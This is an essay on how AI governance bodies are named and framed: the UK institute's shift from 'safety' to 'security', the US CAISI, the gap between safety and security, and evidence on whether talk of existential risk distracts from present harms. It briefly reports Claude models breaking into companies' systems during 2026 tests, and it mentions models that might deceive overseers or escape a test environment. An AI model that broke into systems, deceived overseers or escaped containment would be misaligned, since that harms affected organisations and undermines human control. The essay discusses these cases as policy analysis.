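Critics objected for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, worried that nobody would now deal with a range of harms the government had promised to tackle. He warned that more scandals like those over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain could turn the public against AI. Khlaaf (2025), writing for the AI Now Institute, was more worried about the quality of the security work. Companies were offering their models for military use, and she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would let through systems that hackers could break into or extract secrets from. Giving the work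 on bias to another body would address much of Birtwistle's objection but not Khlaaf's.

### What changed besides the name

The institute was still looking at AI "running amok", though Meyer also wrote that it no longer seemed to be. In a letter of 24 February, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science and technology committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them.

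The table compares the 2023 plan with Kyle's announcements and with the research areas on the AI Security Institute's website in late 2026.

| Subject | Plan, November 2023 | Announcements, February 2025 | Website, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Cyberattacks, and safeguards against misuse in general |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Only "cyber-criminality" | Yes, with a new team | Not listed |
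| Manipulation of people's views | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as "human influence" |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Excluded | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, under alignment, control and autonomy |

The renamed institute clearly still works on more than crime. Three of the seven research areas listed on its website are about whether AI systems will do what people want, the central worry of people who use "AI safety" in its catastrophic sense. Another, "societal resilience", is about helping society cope as AI spreads through critical sectors. The website gives only examples of research areas, so a subject missing from it may still have a team. Bias is the only subject the government deliberately removed.

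Kyle told the critics that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on checking AI products. That answer became weaker in July 2026, when the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that other departments would take over the functions of Kyle's old department. The institute would move to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and policy on misinformation would go to the culture department. The announcement doesn't mention biased algorithms.

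The UK institute has described its mission without using either "safety" or "security". In 2023 the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The *AI Security Institute* page now describes it as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

### Why "security"?

Kyle's letter gives two reasons for the new name. It matched what the public expected of such a body, and over the previous 18 months AI systems had become noticeably better at things that matter for national security. The second reason supports doing more security work, but it doesn't explain why the institute had to stop working on bias, which the 2023 plan had included.

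Meyer thought the government was falling into line with President Trump, and the timing fits. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order the month before, and an order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. In the week of Kyle's speech, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, where Vice President Vance dismissed "AI safety" as the title of a conference "a couple of years ago". The unnecessary promise about free speech also makes more sense if Kyle partly had Americans in mind, some of whom associate AI safety with censorship. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and a minister who wanted money and cooperation from the Home Office and the defence ministry might have chosen the same name without considering the United States.

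### The American institute

The United States dropped "safety" but did not replace it with "security". In 2024 the US Department of Commerce based the strategy of its AI Safety Institute on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

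Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" for far too long "under the guise of national security", then promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick's list of its tasks doesn't mention loss of control, but it includes checking foreign AI systems for hidden back doors and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Neither is a safety task in any of the senses researchers argue about.

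Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

MacKenzie was right about testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 agreements continued in revised form. Carvao was right about the purpose, since the government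 now presents the tests as a matter of national security and international competition.

NIST's announcement of the agreements doesn't use the word "safety", but Axios covered them under the headline *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The journalist still counted testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release as AI safety.

A month later, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), also in the Federal Register, on AI "innovation and security". The order never uses the word "safety", and this time the change in wording comes with a narrower scope. Officials are to designate some systems as "covered frontier models", which developers may choose to show to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their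 cyber abilities. A model that helped amateurs make a biological weapon or deceived its overseers could count as dangerous under Biden's definition, but it wouldn't qualify under Trump's if it was bad at hacking. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements.

### The international network and the summits

In November 2024, ten governments and government bodies from five continents launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to promote "international cooperation on AI safety". By the end of 2025, its two best-known members had dropped "safety" from their names. That December, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

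Officials attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. A simpler explanation is that the members needed a name they could all accept, and none of them objected to "measurement". If so, "measurement" is a new boundary object, because experts on pathogens and experts on discrimination both measure what models do, and the name doesn't commit the network to either subject. The members have kept working together, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul on how to test models well.

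The big international summits had dropped "safety" from their names earlier. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea's meeting in May 2024 was the AI Seoul Summit, although the governments there still issued a statement on "AI Safety Science". France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later.

### Accidents and attacks

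Engineers distinguished safety from security long before these renamings, but governments are using a different distinction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff of Ohio State University, limits safety to *unintended* harm and defines AI security as a system's ability to withstand *intentional* attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They explain the difference with a message, *m*, that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message:

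S = CRC(m)

Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives. If noise has changed the message, he will probably get a different number and know that something is wrong. But the checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum to match. Alice needs a number that also depends on a secret key, *k*, which only she and Bob know:

S = MAC(m, k)

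The two problems need different tools because Eve, unlike noise, is trying to beat the checksum. The same is true of AI. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a chatbot reveal private records. If a thousand customers each send one ordinary prompt, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of them will see the fault. An attacker who searches for such prompts may find one in an afternoon. Testing the chatbot with typical customers would therefore show that it was fairly safe but reveal little about whether it was secure.

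Lin, Sun and Shroff accept that safety and security affect each other. A security failure can become a safety failure, as when a hacker takes over a self-driving car and makes it crash. A safety flaw can also become a security problem, as when people who spread disinformation exploit a model's predictable biases. Some measures help one but hurt the other. Making a model easier to inspect helps engineers find faults, but may also show attackers where it is weak.

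Some cases are harder to classify. If a terrorist asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen and it tells him, the harm isn't an accident from his point of view, because he intends it. But he hasn't stolen the chatbot's data, corrupted it or tricked it, and it worked normally. Lin, Sun and Shroff put deliberate misuse under security, and their main example is a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. If the model has no safeguards to get past, their definition of security doesn't clearly apply. One could call this a safety failure because the developer didn't intend the harm, but by that reasoning nearly every crime committed with AI would be a safety failure.

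The distinction between safety and security also assumes that the attacker is a person. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, the companies suffered a security breach, but Anthropic partly blamed the models' alignment, which Lin, Sun and Shroff class as safety. An engineer containing a model that might deceive her has to plan for an intelligent opponent, as a security specialist would, even though no person intends harm.

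By this distinction, the British institute's name is odd. Bias and loss of control are both unintended, so both belong to safety, yet the government excluded bias and kept loss of control. Fraud and weapons-making are intentional, but the criminal is usually using the AI system, not attacking it. By "security" Kyle seems to have meant protecting the country and its citizens from serious threats, including crime. That is an ordinary meaning of the word, but engineers use it differently, and an institute devoted only to AI security in their sense would protect models from thieves and hackers.

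### Languages with one word for both

Britain's change from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" is hard to translate into many languages. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety), *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) and *guojia anquan* (national security). French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but they don't match the English distinction between "safety" and "security". Canada's AI Safety Institute uses *sécurité* in its French name, and the same word is the obvious translation of "security" in the British institute's new name.

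Translators have to improvise when an English text uses both "safe" and "secure". In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Its Chinese title uses *anquan* for "safe" and *kekao*, which means "reliable", for "secure". A reliable system works under normal conditions but may still be easy to attack.

A single broad word can make an agreement easier to sign, as Wang's argument would predict, but it can also make the agreement harder to carry out. Suppose China and the United States promise to tell each other about "AI safety incidents", and the Chinese text says *anquan*. A Chinese official could reasonably expect to hear about the theft of an American model. An American official who uses the engineers' definition would treat the theft as a security matter and not report it. Each might accuse the other of breaking the agreement,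 although both had followed the text in their own language. The Chinese word could also cover threats to the state, including political ones, that the American official never meant to discuss.

Negotiators can avoid much of the confusion over these terms by naming the event they want to prevent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials in both countries can understand that statement without first agreeing whether it concerns safety or security.

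## Does talk of existential risk draw attention away from present harms?

According to the *distraction argument*, talk of human extinction takes attention, money and political time away from people whom AI is already harming. If a parliamentary committee spends its only AI hearing on machines that might escape human control, it has no time left for defendants imprisoned because of a biased score. The argument became common in 2023, when open letters about the dangers of advanced AI were in the news.

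### Who makes the argument

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is the best-known version of the argument that it does. The editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also argued that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

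In their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the harsher accusation that the people building AGI harm marginalised groups and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. (TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements, including effective altruism and longtermism.) They also trace the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Even if they are right about this history, we can't infer from it whether talk of extinction has reduced anyone's budget for work on bias.

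Critics often add that technology companies benefit when talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. But companies can also find it useful to call such talk a distraction. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved our full attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder criticism. The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects when AGI gets "outsized attention" while existing models urgently need governing.

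*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

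Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. For each effect attributed to such talk, they ask whether it is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than such talk, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear about AI. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

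The distraction argument could be true of the public, governments or research funders, and evidence about one doesn't settle whether it is true of the others.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the main experiment on public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, all American except for 1,500 Britons in Study 2. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they all sounded alike.

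Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3.

If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower concern about immediate harms. The table shows how they changed those ratings, with P-values in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values because they were testing many predictions. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

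| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their likelihood, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact if they happened, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in Study 3, which was larger and in which each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. Even if the true change is halfway between the two results, it is a fall of only about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

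This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of alarming news. People rating harms also don't have to choose between them. A person can give both kinds nine out of ten and still write to her representative about only one. A stricter test would ask people to divide a fixed sum of money between the two.

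A much smaller survey, described on the Effective Altruism Forum, had a similar result. *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, an AI Safety Fundamentals student project with 82 respondents, found that people more concerned about AI safety also tended to be more concerned about AI bias. The correlation was 0.28, but with so few respondents the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.47. Respondents who answered questions about safety first were also more supportive of policies against bias, but this was the only significant result among six comparisons (three measures of concern, with either subject first). Even if question order made no difference, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one such result.

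Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* reports a survey from early 2025 in which about 2,800 American adults rated statements about AI from −3 to +3. A statement about problems such as bias and privacy averaged 1.4, and one about severe danger from AI averaged 1.2. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Half the respondents saw a version of the first statement that put these problems ahead of "speculative" ones, and this version averaged only 1.0. Most people apparently don't see the two concerns as competing unless someone presents them that way.

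### News and policy

Politicians and officials have limited time, so it is more plausible that existential risk crowds out present harms for them than for survey respondents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

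News coverage is one influence on those agendas. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from 27 countries and found that existential risks were a small part of the reporting on AI's dangers, ranking fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks and ahead of environmental ones. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), coverage of AI grew so much after November 2022 that almost any related topic got more space, though the tone became more alarmist. Neither finding suggests that coverage of extinction pushed other harms out of the news.

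Critics often say that existential risk gets more prominence than experts think it deserves. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in mid-2024 to name their biggest worry. Only 3% named existential risk, but only 4.5% named bias, and a further 4% named alignment and control, which was a separate category. The answers were so varied that the same method would make almost any single worry look overrated. The survey also provides little evidence about how officials spend their time.

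Laws are more direct evidence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks. The veto became weaker evidence a year later, when California passed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risks, but the state has now legislated on both kinds of harm.

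The 2023 AI Safety Summit fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling the wider harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing the event to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming even though habitat loss also matters. Their defence is reasonable if others are in fact dealing with the wider harms.

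Britain later decided that its AI institute would stop working on bias but keep working on loss of control. Ministers justified the change on grounds of crime and national security, so fear of extinction doesn't explain it very well, even though the result seems to fit the distraction argument.

These are only examples, and nobody appears to have measured whether talk about extinction led governments to do less about present harms. The data for a first attempt exist. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 laws and other documents, mostly American, on how thoroughly they cover each of 24 kinds of risk. An analyst could check whether new documents covered discrimination less thoroughly as coverage of loss of control increased, but would still have to rule out other causes, such as a change of president.

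### Research money

A survey of the public can't show how a grant-maker divides a budget. A foundation's directors might worry equally about two problems and still have money for only one.

The few available records show no sudden drop in funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its support for Gebru's institute, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without giving a timetable. These records cover only a few funders, and the grants might have been larger without the talk of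 extinction.

Critics can reply that far more money goes to catastrophic risks than to present harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list this imbalance among ethics researchers' complaints and note that some people on the other side dispute it. But the imbalance doesn't show that the money would otherwise go to present harms. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI, its money might go to vaccines rather than to audits of sentencing tools. Interest in existential risk is more likely to divert money from present harms where one budget covers both, as at a government research agency or a company. No published study seems to have followed such a budget before and after its managers became interested in existential risk.

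The output of ethics research hasn't shrunk either, to judge by the growth in conference papers that Silva and Oduro found.

### Häggström's reply

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the supply of attention has to be fixed. He says publicity for one field might increase interest in the whole subject and so bring some benefit to the other field. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on AI's effects on society, half of them about ethics. If a scare about extinction raises the total to 150 and the share for ethics drops to 40%, ethics gets 60 articles instead of 50. With that drop in share, ethics gets more coverage whenever the total grows by more than a quarter. Häggström treats the actual effect as an empirical question and calls the evidence preliminary.

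Häggström goes further in the abstract of his published chapter (2026), saying that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. Some of it clearly does. Gebru and Torres quoted Geoffrey Hinton's remark that being replaced by machines is a more serious threat than bias but, as Häggström points out, left out the ending, where Hinton added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

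Häggström considers whether existential risk is real a more crucial issue than whether talk of it crowds out attention to present harms. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, has called existential risk a "ghost story", and Häggström accepts that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere. He thinks she is wrong. They understand each other well enough, but they disagree about what AI is likely to do.

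### The reverse complaint

People who fear extinction can complain in turn that talk of present harms draws attention away from existential risk. Bristow and colleagues report this group's worry that dealing only with present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the 2023 editorial, argues that such an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong. If people ignore a real risk of extinction because a journal told them to stop talking about it, nobody can correct the mistake.

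Häggström expected to find AI ethics and AI safety researchers telling each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He says safety researchers rarely object to ethicists' work and mostly resent being told to stop talking. Häggström places himself mainly on the safety side, so he may notice its grievances more easily.

There is even less evidence for the reverse complaint, that talk of present harms draws attention away from existential risk. In the survey of 82 students, answering questions about bias first didn't reduce concern about safety, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Some safety researchers reject the idea that the two concerns compete. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan in *TIME*, argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

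### Does the label itself make a difference?

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have randomly varied the labels "AI risk", "AI safety" and "AI security" while keeping everything else the same. Claims about how these words affect an audience, including Sharkey's case for saying "AI accidents", therefore rest mostly on anecdote.

The closest test is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers who had published at leading venues. It asked 1,329 of them how much society should prioritise "AI safety research". They all saw a definition with four examples, including research on long-term existential risks. A randomly chosen group also saw a fifth, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models.

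The extra example made almost no difference. The two groups' answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough that a true difference above about 0.15 is unlikely. Overall, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. The small difference between the groups is modest evidence, at least among AI researchers, against the fear that including bias in AI safety reduces support for the field. Legislators who dislike anything "woke" might react differently. The definition was also already broad without the extra example, and both groups saw the same label.

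Other experiments vary the content of the message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public responds more to harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, than to extinction. If extinction messages move few people, they probably don't take much public energy away from other causes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which a message that combined present and future harms worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. The message began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes.

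A fairly cheap survey could test the label's effect. Researchers could show several thousand voters the same summary of a bill, randomly calling it an "AI safety", "AI security" or "AI risk" bill, and ask whether they supported it and which harms they thought it covered. Comparing the answers by party would also show whether "safety" sounds left-wing to conservatives, as some of its supporters fear.
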